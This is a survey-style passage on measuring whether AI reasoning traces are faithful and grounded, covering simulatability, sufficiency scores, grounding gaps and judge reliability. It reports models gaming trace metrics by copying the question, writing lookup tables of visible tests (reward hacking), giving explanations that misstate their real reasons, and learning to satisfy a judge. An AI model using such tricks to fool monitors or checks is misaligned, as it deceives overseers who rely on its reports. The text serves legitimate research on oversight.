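Liu and colleagues test whether a model depends on the earlier steps a reader would expect it to. They divide its total dependence, D, into D₂, which comes from steps that logically support the one being written, and D₁, which comes from everything else. For the line 340 + 78 = 418, dependence on the lines that gave 340 and 78 counts toward D₂, and dependence on an irrelevant remark counts toward D₁. A low D₁/D shows that the model relies mostly on the expected steps, but it could still be using different information from them than a reader would.

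Researchers could get better evidence about meaning by inserting several different mistakes and checking each new answer against the one that the ordinary meaning predicts. If the answer always changes by the same amount as the 78, the model is probably treating the 78 as a number and adding it.

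## Tests of whether another reader can use the trace

Researchers can also check what the words of a trace mean by giving them to a reader outside the model, usually a second language model. This requires only the text, so it works without access to the original model's weights.

### Finding the answer from the trace alone

The SR measure from Yu and colleagues has four steps:

1. Delete the model's answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word.
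2. Give a second model, the verifier, the question and the edited trace, and record its answer.
3. Give the verifier only the edited trace, and record its answer again.
4. Score 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ, then average over questions.

The instructions tell the verifier to follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge, and report that it found no answer if the trace doesn't lead to one. If the trace is sufficient, seeing the question should make no difference.

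The table shows imagined results for three traces, all from runs in which the model answered 418 to 17 × 24.

| Trace after step 1 | Verifier's answer with the question | Verifier's answer without it | SR | Stricter SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, now add them" | 418 | 418 | 1 | 1 |
| "I need to multiply 17 by 24 carefully" | 408 | 408 | 1 | 0 |
| "Split the second number into tens and units, multiply each by the first, and add" | 408 | None | 0 | 0 |

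The second trace contains no reasoning, but it scores 1 because it repeats the question and the verifier did the multiplication itself, despite its instructions. Neither of the verifier's answers matches the model's answer of 418, but the formula compares them only with each other. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score well without containing every necessary step.

Their stricter version, SR−, also deletes paraphrases of the question. They added it because a model rewarded for SR could learn to copy the question into its trace. Deciding what to delete takes some judgement, since a line like 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 restates the question but also does part of the calculation.

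Yu and colleagues are more confident about low scores, which they take as a sign that the trace is vague. The third trace is a counterexample. Anyone who has the question can follow it, and it scores 0 only because it doesn't repeat the numbers, which is a minor fault if the monitor will also see the prompt.

They also report that SR hardly depends on the verifier, because scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97. But both are small models from the same developer, and a much stronger verifier might fill larger gaps in a trace.

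### Predicting the model's other answers

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers to related questions. Suppose the professor's guess changes from 418 to 428. The original trace contains only a multiplication, so an observer who relies on it will expect 418 again. If the model is copying the professor, it will answer 428. The observer would have predicted this if the trace had mentioned the copying. Simulatability can therefore penalise a trace for omitting a cause, which SR cannot do.

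One difficulty, which *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out, is that observers may predict from their own knowledge of the world instead of the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have a predictor model guess twice. It sees the original question, the model's answer and the related question both times, but sees the model's explanation only the second time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-phase design. Mayne and colleagues' measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

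NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictor less accurate.

The related questions should be close to the original question. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The explanation doesn't include the weight of a dollar bill, so an observer couldn't predict from it alone whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

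Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets of two-way decisions: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a job, income, bank marketing, and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. In the first six, each related question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Across 18 models and 7,000 question pairs, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 points. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, with GPT-5.2 at 34.7%. They conclude that self-explanations contain information about how models decide. They also argue that NSG will remain useful as models improve, whereas cue tests stop working once models resist the cues.

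Some failures don't show in the averages. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although a preference for not intervening would have meant letting the women die.

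 In both versions the four men died and the four women lived, which the stated principle would not have predicted.

### What the gain consists of

Much of the improvement came from cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. Without an explanation, predictors expected too many changes. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of these cases, and the explanation cut this to 20.4%. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied NSG to the traces of three open reasoning models and found that reading the trace lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points on questions where the answer did change. An observer most needs to know the model's reasons in these cases, but a persuasive argument for the original answer may make the observer expect that answer again.

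Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would work as well as the model's own by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points in all five families, which they interpret as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The drops were small, however. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so another model's explanation provided 88% of the benefit, and it provided a larger share in the other families.

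The score also depends on the predictor. The accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report give an NSG of about 34% with Qwen3-32B as the predictor and 23% with Gemini 3 Flash, which predicts better without help. Scores from studies that use different predictors are therefore not directly comparable.

These results mostly concern explanations that models wrote for users. When Mayne and colleagues gave predictors the raw traces of Qwen3 models instead, NSG was consistently lower. The traces were more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant reasons harder to find. Lewis-Lim and colleagues still measured an NSG of 29.8% to 38.4% for traces before any further training, so traces can help an observer too.

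Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, got a negative result on less orderly tasks. Their automated investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. Predictors then judged whether a given edit would change a behaviour. For both models tested, predictions were no better with the model's own explanation than with the transcript alone, even when Claude Opus 4.8 was the predictor.

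Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. A patient record has about ten features, and a model can name the ones that mattered. In an open conversation, the cause of a behaviour could be almost any detail of the prompt, and the investigator deliberately chose behaviour that was hard to anticipate. There is therefore good evidence for self-explanations of routine decisions based on a few listed features, but little for self-explanations of the odd behaviour that an auditor is most likely to investigate.

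### The ceiling set by inconsistent answers

If a model answers a question one way 60% of the time and another way 40%, no observer can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. Researchers estimate this limit by sampling the model's answer to each related question repeatedly and measuring how often the most common answer appears.

Suppose that predictor would reach 0.88 accuracy in the earlier example. The highest possible NSG would be 0.18 / 0.30, or 60%, so the measured 30% is half the maximum. If the model later becomes less consistent and the ceiling drops to 0.82, a trace that still provides half the attainable gain will raise accuracy only to 0.76, and NSG will fall to 20%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the fall in NSG after length training to this effect.

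Inconsistency doesn't explain most of the shortfall in existing models. Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 35.6% for Qwen3-32B, which had a ceiling of 77.8%, and 34.9% for Gemma 3 27B, which had a ceiling of 91.0%.

NSG also gives no credit for an honest report of indecision. In a dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. This could be accurate, but it would not help anyone predict the model's next choice.

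### Readers that continue the reasoning

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) test whether other models can continue a trace from partway through. Their method, REMUL, cuts a trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models each receive the question and each partial trace, continue the reasoning and give an answer. The score is how many of the nine listener answers match the original model's answer. A match counts even if both answers are wrong.

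The running example has four lines, so the cuts fall after 24 = 20 + 4, after 17 × 20 = 340 and after 17 × 4 = 78. Listeners that multiply correctly will answer 408 after each of the first two cuts. If they all accept the 78 after the third cut, they will answer 418, and the trace will score three out of nine.

But the listeners also see the professor's guess. If they copy it, the same trace scores nine, even though they needed nothing from the trace. A correct derivation of 408 would also score nine with listeners that could solve the problem unaided. The score isn't compared with how the listeners do without a trace. This matters less when the score is used as a training reward, because GRPO compares responses to the same question, but it makes raw scores hard to interpret.

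Sivakumaran and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it leads a listener to the speaker's conclusion without revealing the answer. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, this tests whether the trace communicates well, but the speaker may have reached its answer another way.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed explicit statements of the answer from complete traces and gave the traces to five models in place of their own reasoning. On 100 medical calculations, sharing a trace raised the rate at which pairs of models agreed from 25% to as much as 66%, though some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 45% with an empty trace to 24% with traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

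### Usable traces and used traces

A high score on any of these tests is evidence that the trace contains information a reader can use, but it doesn't show that the model itself used that information. For example, if a model recalls 408 and then writes out a full derivation, SR is 1 and any competent listener can finish the derivation, but CIR is close to 0.

Suppose another model can't do the multiplication without notes, and writes only "340, 68" before answering 408. Removing the notes would change its answer, so CIR is high. A verifier that sees only the notes has no indication that the numbers should be added, so SR is 0.

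Experiments give some support for both kinds of mismatch. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when an answer formed internally with when it appeared in the trace, across nine open-weight models. When the two times differed, the models had most often settled on an answer early and kept writing. The text written after that point can still be clear to a reader.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics traces in which some words were out of order. These models were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean traces, although none of the traces they wrote passed an automatic check. A model can therefore do well while writing traces that are useless as derivations, but the experiments did not measure how much the answers depended on those traces.

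A derivation the model didn't use can still get a high NSG score if it leads to the same answers as the model's real method on the related questions. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing questions on which the two would give different answers. They can change the professor's guess to detect copying, and use larger numbers to detect recall, since the model is unlikely to have memorised those answers.

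## Grounding tests: checking steps against documents, images and premises

A trace can be easy to follow and still rest on invented facts. Grounding tests look for this by comparing the steps of a trace with the material they are supposed to rest on. Nearly all of them follow the same procedure:

1. Split the trace into claims.
2. Find the evidence for each claim.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
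4. Combine the judgements into a score.

### How the choices change the score

The last line of the four-line trace for 17 × 24 is read here as the claim that the product is 418. The third line, 17 × 4 = 78, is false. The last line follows from the earlier lines but not from the question. This trace can score anything from 0 to 0.75, depending on the tester's choices.

| Claims | What counts as evidence | How the scores combine | Score |
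|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines | The question and earlier lines | Average | 0.75 |
| Four lines | The question only | Average | 0.50 |
| Four lines | The question, with the professor's guess accepted as support for 418 | Average | 0.75 |
| Four lines | The question and earlier lines | Weakest line | 0 |
| The whole trace | The question | One verdict | 0 |

Averaging the scores of individual lines rewards padding. If the model added ten correct but irrelevant lines, the score in the first row would rise from 0.75 to 0.93. Scoring by the weakest line is biased against long traces, because they have more chances to contain a bad step.

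The result of a grounding test also depends on the judge. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates how likely a premise is to entail a claim, contradict it, or do neither. It takes little compute to run but can reject a reasonable claim that the premise supports only implicitly. A language model acting as judge can accept looser support, but it may also accept claims that the premise doesn't support.

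### Documents

Search agents are models that alternate between reasoning and querying a search engine. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures for them and also uses these measures as rewards in a training method called VERITAS. The table gives the scores of Search-R1, an agent trained with a reward that depended only on the answer. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and HotpotQA contains questions that require several linked facts.

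| Measure | What it checks | Judged by | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think–search | The reasoning just before a query gives a reason for it | Language model | 93.5% | 81.7% |
| Information–think | The reasoning just after a retrieved passage makes proper use of it | Language model | 68.5% | 56.4% |
| Think–answer | The last block of reasoning supports the answer | Word match | 80.8% | 77.4% |
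| Think–answer | The same | Entailment model | 58.3% | 46.1% |

Information–think is the only one of the three measures that compares the trace with a document. An agent could misread a passage, search and answer in line with that misreading, and still get full marks on the other two.

The two versions of think–answer differ by 22 points on one dataset and 31 on the other. Word matching checks whether the answer appears in the reasoning, so it would count "418 can't be right" as support for 418. But it isn't always more lenient than the entailment model. For another agent, DeSA-3B, word matching gave 45.2% on Natural Questions, while the entailment model gave 72.6%.

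Accuracy does not predict these scores well. A variant of Search-R1 trained with an added format reward answered 48.8% of Natural Questions correctly, against 48.0% for the original, but its information–think score was only 24.1%. The answer appeared in the variant's last block of reasoning only 3.2% of the time, so the variant may have written very little reasoning that could count toward either measure.

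Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, use a graded score for medical and legal questions. For a heart patient, each premise *p* combines the main complaint and history with one other source, such as an imaging report or a retrieved document. The score for the model's written reasoning *r* against that premise is

*s*(*p*) = P(*p* entails *r*) − P(*p* contradicts *r*),

which runs from −1 to +1. The researchers then take either the average over all premises or the score furthest from zero, keeping its sign. Suppose an X-ray report scores 0.9, a physical examination 0.1 and an electrocardiogram −0.4. The strongest score is 0.9 and the average is 0.2. If the electrocardiogram contradicted the reasoning more clearly and scored −0.95, the strongest score would switch to −0.95, while the average would fall only to about 0.02.

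On bar exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B's strongest-premise score was 49.5 out of 100 and its average score was 13.9. For heart patients, the two scores were close, at 49.4 and 46.9. The bar exam average may be low because many of the retrieved passages were irrelevant.

A different approach is to check what an agent looked at. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, plant a fault in a data pipeline and ask an agent to find the cause. In their running example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates is a day out of date. Since the researchers planted the fault, they know which objects connect it to the symptom: the exchange rates, the payments converted at those rates, and the revenue table built from the payments. Their measure is

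evidence recall = (objects on this path that the agent inspected) / (objects on this path).

An agent that opens only the revenue table and then correctly blames the exchange rates has a recall of 1/3. Kwok and colleagues count a correct answer as unsupported if recall is below 1/2.

This measure needs no judge, but it does not assess what the agent wrote. An agent that opened every table would score perfect recall, so the researchers also report precision, the share of inspected objects that lie on the path. Recall can also be too strict. In 7 of the 64 test tasks, an agent could take a shortest route from the symptom to the fault and still cover less than half of the accepted path.

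### The grounding gap

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Evidence supports 50 of those 80 answers. The grounding gap is 80 − 50 = 30 points, and the unsupported share of the correct answers is 30/80, or 37.5%.

| Model and task | Correct | Correct and supported | Gap | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 37.5% |
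| Llama-3.3-70B, bar exam | 82.1% | 50.4% | 31.7 points | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, database faults | 68.8% | 58.6% | 10.2 points | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, database faults | 19.5% | 16.4% | 3.1 points | 16% |

The last two rows show why both figures are useful. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is more than three times that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, mainly because it gets more answers right. The two models' correct answers lack support about equally often. Similarly, a gap that grows during training may reflect only rising accuracy. A shrinking gap can also mislead. If a model went from 80 correct and 50 supported answers to 60 correct and 40 supported, its gap would shrink even though it gave fewer supported answers.

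On the bar exam, 39% of correct predictions lacked evidence. Tamo and colleagues describe this as nearly half, but their 50.4% is a share of all answers, not of correct ones. They count reasoning as supported when its strongest score is above 0.5 and as contradicted when it is below −0.5. Contradicted reasoning accounts for only 6 points of the 32-point gap. The other 26 or so come from inconclusive scores between those thresholds, where some of the reasoning may be sound legal inference that the entailment model failed to detect.

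In the database tasks, all 75 unsupported correct answers across seven models came from cases where something visibly failed, such as a build or a test. In the cases where a number was wrong but nothing failed, all 105 correct answers had enough support. When someone renames a column, for instance, the error message can include the missing column's name, so an agent can identify the cause from the message without tracing anything. Replacing the precise symptom with a vague one and hiding the logs removed GPT-5-mini's unsupported correct answers, but also cut its accuracy from 35% to 10%.

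### What imitation does to grounding

Supervised fine-tuning on well-supported examples might seem a natural way to close the gap. In both studies it often did the opposite.

Tamo and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on diagnoses with written reasoning. Average grounding fell in five models and rose in the two that had started lowest. For Gemma-3-27B, it fell from 37.1 to 1.2. They write that this model's accuracy stayed similar, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 52.2 to 36.6 in their results. Four of the five models that lost grounding also lost accuracy, and the simpler explanation for those four is that the fine-tuning went badly.

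Llama-3.2-3B is the exception, because its average grounding fell from 45.3 to 34.8 even as its F1 rose from 37.0 to 49.1. The share of its diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 41.3%, but unsupported correct diagnoses grew faster, so the supported share of its correct diagnoses fell from 72.5% to 67.0%.

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on demonstrations that all included inspecting the relevant evidence. Accuracy on new cases rose from 22.8% to 34.1%, but the share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from 9.8% to 39.3%. The model was therefore both correct and supported in 20.6% of cases before fine-tuning and 20.7% afterwards, so essentially all the extra correct answers were unsupported. Average evidence recall over all answers, right and wrong, barely moved (0.83 to 0.84), so reporting only that average would have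 hidden the change.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that short demonstrations taught the model to commit to an answer quickly. Their second comparison points the same way, but the printed figures for the fine-tuned model cannot be right, because the rate of unsupported correct answers (20.0%) is higher than the rate of correct answers (17.1%).

By contrast, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but not evidence improved grounding. In three of the medical models that Tamo and colleagues trained this way, average grounding rose from 45 to 56, from 34 to 39 and from 22 to 26. In Kwok and colleagues' model, the unsupported share on the renamed-column faults fell from 62% to 29%. This is probably because the model's own attempts succeeded more often when they followed the evidence, which is the condition that Wen and colleagues' theorem requires. Adding a reward for evidence improved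 grounding further in both studies. Average grounding rose to 77, 54 and 38 in the three medical models, and the unsupported share on the database faults fell to 21%.

### Images

A reasoning trace about a picture can go wrong in two ways. A step can misdescribe the picture, which is a failure of step-level visual grounding, or the final answer can disagree with the trace's conclusion, which is a failure of answer consistency.

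Suppose a question asks for the difference between two bars on a chart, one at 40 and the other at 25. A model that reads both bars correctly, works out 15 and then answers 25 has grounded steps, but its answer is inconsistent with them. A model that misreads the bars as 45 and 30, works out 15 and answers 15 is consistent and correct, but two of its steps are ungrounded.

Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, apply a broader check to whole responses. A judge model sees the question, the image and the response, and applies four criteria:

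- The response identifies the visual details that matter to the task.
- It uses visual evidence to rule out the other options.
- It avoids speculative language.
- It ties the final answer to something specific in the image.

A response counts as ungrounded if it fails any one of the tests. Of the correct responses the model gave on its first look at the image, 22.9% were ungrounded. In one case, the model correctly answered "Tizen" to a question about a chart, but did so by matching colours instead of reading the labels.

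The 22.9% can include correct responses that didn't misdescribe the image. A model that reads a bar correctly but writes "probably 40" fails the third criterion, and one that goes straight to the right option may fail the second. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, is from the same family as the model it judged, and Peng and colleagues have not compared its verdicts with human ones. They used the check to select training examples, where wrongly flagging a few responses does little harm.

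They also measured how widely the model's attention spread over the image, and found that it narrowed as the model reasoned in 98.0% of 2,510 samples. They call this a proxy rather than a direct measure of grounding. Attention might also narrow because the model has found the relevant part of the image.

Some vision models write coordinates into their traces to mark the parts of the image they mean. Readers can check these coordinates against the image, but Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models use them in *Where and Why Is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*. Each time a model wrote a coordinate, the researchers replaced it with a random one and let the model continue. Editing the coordinates after the trace was finished would have been a weaker test, because a sentence such as "so A is to the left of B" would have preserved what the model had already worked out from the original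 coordinates.

Using random coordinates changed the accuracy of four open models by less than one point on two sets of spatial questions and one set of questions about fine visual detail. On counting questions, two of the four models lost about three points. The original coordinates may have been accurate, but on most tasks the models' answers hardly depended on them.

Yan and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B with and without coordinates in their traces. After reinforcement learning, the results were:

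| Type of task | Benchmarks | Effect of writing coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 | Accuracy rose by 3.4 and 2.1 points |
| Spatial reasoning | 6 | No significant gain on any, and significant losses of 1.7 to 5.5 points on three |
| Fine visual detail | 3 | No significant difference |

The researchers propose that coordinates help when words cannot pick out the object. A trace can refer to "the red mug" in words, but a model counting forty identical bricks has to keep track of which ones it has already counted. In artificial tasks that included tracing and counting, coordinates helped greatly when the objects had no labels, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers added labels.

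Accuracy also depended little on the quality of the grounding, except in counting. As Yan and colleagues randomised more of the coordinates in the training examples, the models relied less on their own coordinates. Accuracy stayed roughly flat on spatial questions and visual detail but fell steadily on counting.

### Premises and proofs

In mathematics and logic, the evidence for a step is the question and the earlier steps, and a program can sometimes check the step against them exactly. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* introduces trace coherence, a measure based on first-order logic (a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations). A trace is coherent if its individual steps contain no errors, and to be valid it must also prove its conclusion.

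The two can come apart without a single false line. Consider this attempt at 17 × 24:

- 17 × 20 = 340
- 17 × 2 = 34
- 340 + 34 = 374

Each line is correct arithmetic, and the last uses the results of the first two. But together they compute 17 × 22, not 17 × 24. The mistake is the unwritten step 24 = 20 + 2, so a checker that examines the written lines one at a time finds no error. The same problem arises when a proof covers only three of four possible cases.

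In one experiment, GRPO training of a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems improved coherence overall, especially on problems that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. The more coherent solutions were not necessarily valid or correct, so a rise in step-level scores during training is weak evidence that the model has learned to write valid proofs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, checked both the steps and the conclusion. They generated logic puzzles with made-up words, each giving a list of facts and rules and four candidate conclusions, of which exactly one follows. They trained Qwen3-4B on these puzzles with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They then took the 1,768 correct responses out of 2,000 on new puzzles and audited them in three steps:

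1. A parser extracted every statement of the form "Alice is (not) a cat", skipping hypothetical ones marked by words such as "suppose".
2. A theorem prover checked whether each statement followed from the puzzle's facts and rules.
3. The researchers checked whether the final answer followed from the statements before it.

Each response contained about 50 such statements, and 94.6% of the statements followed from the puzzle. The final answer followed from earlier statements in 89.4% of responses. Wang and colleagues treat the remaining 10.6% as an upper limit on unsupported answers, because the audit also fails responses that skip an obvious step or reach the answer by eliminating the other three.

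This is strong evidence that an outcome reward can produce mostly sound reasoning on a task that is hard to do without such reasoning. A trace's persuasiveness doesn't affect the prover's verdict, and the made-up words keep the model from recalling answers. But the 94.6% is an average that leaves nearly three unsupported statements per response. If these fell at random, only about 6% of responses would have none. The figure may also include facts copied from the puzzle, which follow trivially. Because Wang and colleagues did not audit the model before training, the result doesn't show how much of this soundness came from the reward.

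They did audit a copy of the model fine-tuned on correct proofs. It wrote about seven statements per response. Of these statements, 98.2% followed from the puzzle, and the final answer followed from the statements 97.7% of the time. Imitating demonstrations therefore doesn't always weaken grounding. The training examples here were complete proofs for the same kind of puzzle as the test, whereas the database model had to find evidence for faults that its demonstrations might not have covered.

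Scoring the form of an argument is much easier than checking its support. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) labels each sentence of a trace by its role, such as claim, evidence or qualification, and rewards sequences such as evidence followed by a claim. The score correlated with accuracy at 0.74 across seven models and 39 benchmarks, but it does not check whether the evidence is true. For example, "17 × 4 = 78, so the product is 418" has the same form as "17 × 4 = 68, so the product is 408".

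### Support that the answer did not need

Any grounding test that compares text with evidence would pass a citation that the model found after settling on its answer, as in the earlier example of Germany's capital. Evidence recall would also pass such a citation if the model opened the right documents before submitting the answer.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether their agents' answers depended on the evidence they inspected. They reran 55 tasks with one model and, whenever it opened an object on the accepted path, replaced the contents with a notice that access was restricted. Of the 17 answers that had been correct and supported, only 2 changed. The agents may have found the same information elsewhere, which the experiment did not prevent. Still, the result gives little reason to think that when evidence recall is high, the evidence determined the answer. They also didn't rerun the tasks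 with nothing hidden, so even those two changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

A separate problem is that a judge that resembles the model may share its mistakes. If both misread the same faint label in a chart, the judge will approve the step. Training against a judge makes this worse, since the model can learn to produce whatever the judge accepts. Tamo and colleagues looked for this by rescoring their models with a second entailment model that was not used in training. Training with the grounding reward raised the share of correct and supported diagnoses by 5 to 30 points under the original scorer, depending on the model, and by 1 to 16 points under the second. They attribute the difference to the second scorer's lack of medical training, but the same pattern would appear if a model had partly learned to produce what the first scorer accepts.

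## How the measures are validated and where they disagree

Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning process directly. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaithCoT-Bench* that researchers therefore have no ground truth for calibrating measures of faithfulness. Researchers have to check these measures against a substitute.

| Substitute | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a known reason | Researchers give the model a fact or a shortcut that should drive its answer | The model may answer for some other reason |
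| A task with a forced route | The model cannot solve the task without writing steps | Needing the text doesn't mean that the text says what happened |
| Human labels | Experts read traces and mark them as faithful or unfaithful | The experts see only the text |
| Another measure | Researchers check whether two measures agree | Both may share a fault, or they may measure different things |

Evidence of why a model gave an answer is most convincing when the answer itself shows the reason. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing tests they could see. Some of the resulting programs were lookup tables of those tests, so the researchers could identify the shortcut without reading the reasoning trace.

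The case for forced routes rests on the limit on single-pass computation that Nwadike and colleagues describe. If a model solves problems too deep for one pass, its partial results must have passed through the written tokens, so a necessity measure that scores those traces near zero is wrong. A problem as small as 17 × 24 is unsuitable because a model may recall the product. Nwadike and colleagues also warn that a model trained on thousands of similar questions may be completing a familiar pattern. Forced routes supply only cases where the trace mattered, so they cannot test whether a measure gives low scores to traces that didn't matter.

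### Editing what the model believes

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create pairs of explanations in which one should be faithful and the other unfaithful. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only for the first.

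They score each measure on its diagnosticity, a quantity that *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced for other kinds of explanation:

D = P(the measure scores *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*).

A measure that ranked the pairs at random would score 0.5. The table covers two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering questions that need several facts. CC-SHAP, the only measure here that does not edit the trace, estimates how much each word of the prompt contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of estimates.

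| Measure | Lowest of 8 scores | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Filler tokens | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the measures often fail to beat a random baseline. Paraphrasing did best. All eight of its scores were above 0.5, and five were significantly above it. No measure scored significantly above 0.5 on the questions that needed several facts.

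These results count against the measures, but less than they seem to. Early answering and filler tokens test whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning text. Both explanations of why Rihanna isn't a singer give the model a reason to say no, so a good test of dependence could score them equally. Low diagnosticity shows that these tests don't detect a mismatch between the explanation and what the model believes, but they weren't designed to detect one.

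The edits also didn't always work. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other copy's. The models nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from the analogies, so neither is reliable.

Measures that only return yes or no did far worse. The yes-or-no version of early answering scored 0.03 on fact-checking with Qwen, while the graded version scored 0.75. Most of that difference probably comes from ties. The formula counts a tie between the two explanations as a failure, so verdicts chosen by coin flip would score 0.25. Yes-or-no measures do lose information, but their scores shouldn't be compared with a baseline of 0.5.

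### Expert labels and planted errors

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled 1,183 traces from four models on logic, mathematics, biology and questions that invite common misconceptions. They looked for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, and marked 389 as unfaithful. Their agreement on the final labels was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but by then they had discussed disputed cases and discarded those they couldn't settle.

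The deeper problem is that experts label the traces from the text alone. An arithmetic slip on 17 × 4 and a copied guess can produce identical text, so an expert has to give both traces the same label, and one of them must be wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that visible signs are a proxy, and propose checking them against models' internal activity in future work.

They then tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces. These are the average F1 scores for some of them over the 16 combinations of model and question set:

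| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Paraphrase | 40 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Inserted mistake | 45 |
| Judge model, step by step | 55 |
| Judge model, whole trace | 62 |

The editing tests look poor compared with simple baselines. Over the whole collection, marking every trace as unfaithful would give an F1 of 49, and marking only those with wrong answers would give 52. These pooled scores aren't strictly comparable with averages over subsets, but the editing tests clearly add little beyond these baselines.

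The judges' lead is harder to interpret because a judge model reads the same text as the experts and looks for similar faults. It should therefore agree with them whether or not those faults reveal anything about how the evaluated model reached its answer. An editing test could disagree with the experts because it detected something they couldn't see. The judges' advantage also shrank on stronger models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces for biology questions, the whole-trace judge scored 42.5, while a test that removed steps scored 66.7.

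Researchers who plant an error in a sound trace don't need expert opinion about that error. For *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. They had a model rewrite one middle step in each so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps. Judges saw either the altered step with the steps before it, or the whole solution. The researchers also gave them the unaltered versions to measure false alarms.

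| Judge | One step: caught | One step: false alarms | Whole trace: caught | Whole trace: false alarms | Whole trace: exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

When judging whole traces, the judges reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound ones, so their detection rates alone make them look more accurate than they are. Measured by g-mean², o4-mini's score falls from 0.82 on single steps to 0.56 on whole traces, and GPT-4.1's falls from 0.73 to 0.40. A researcher who uses a judge to follow traces through training would do better to have it check one step at a time.

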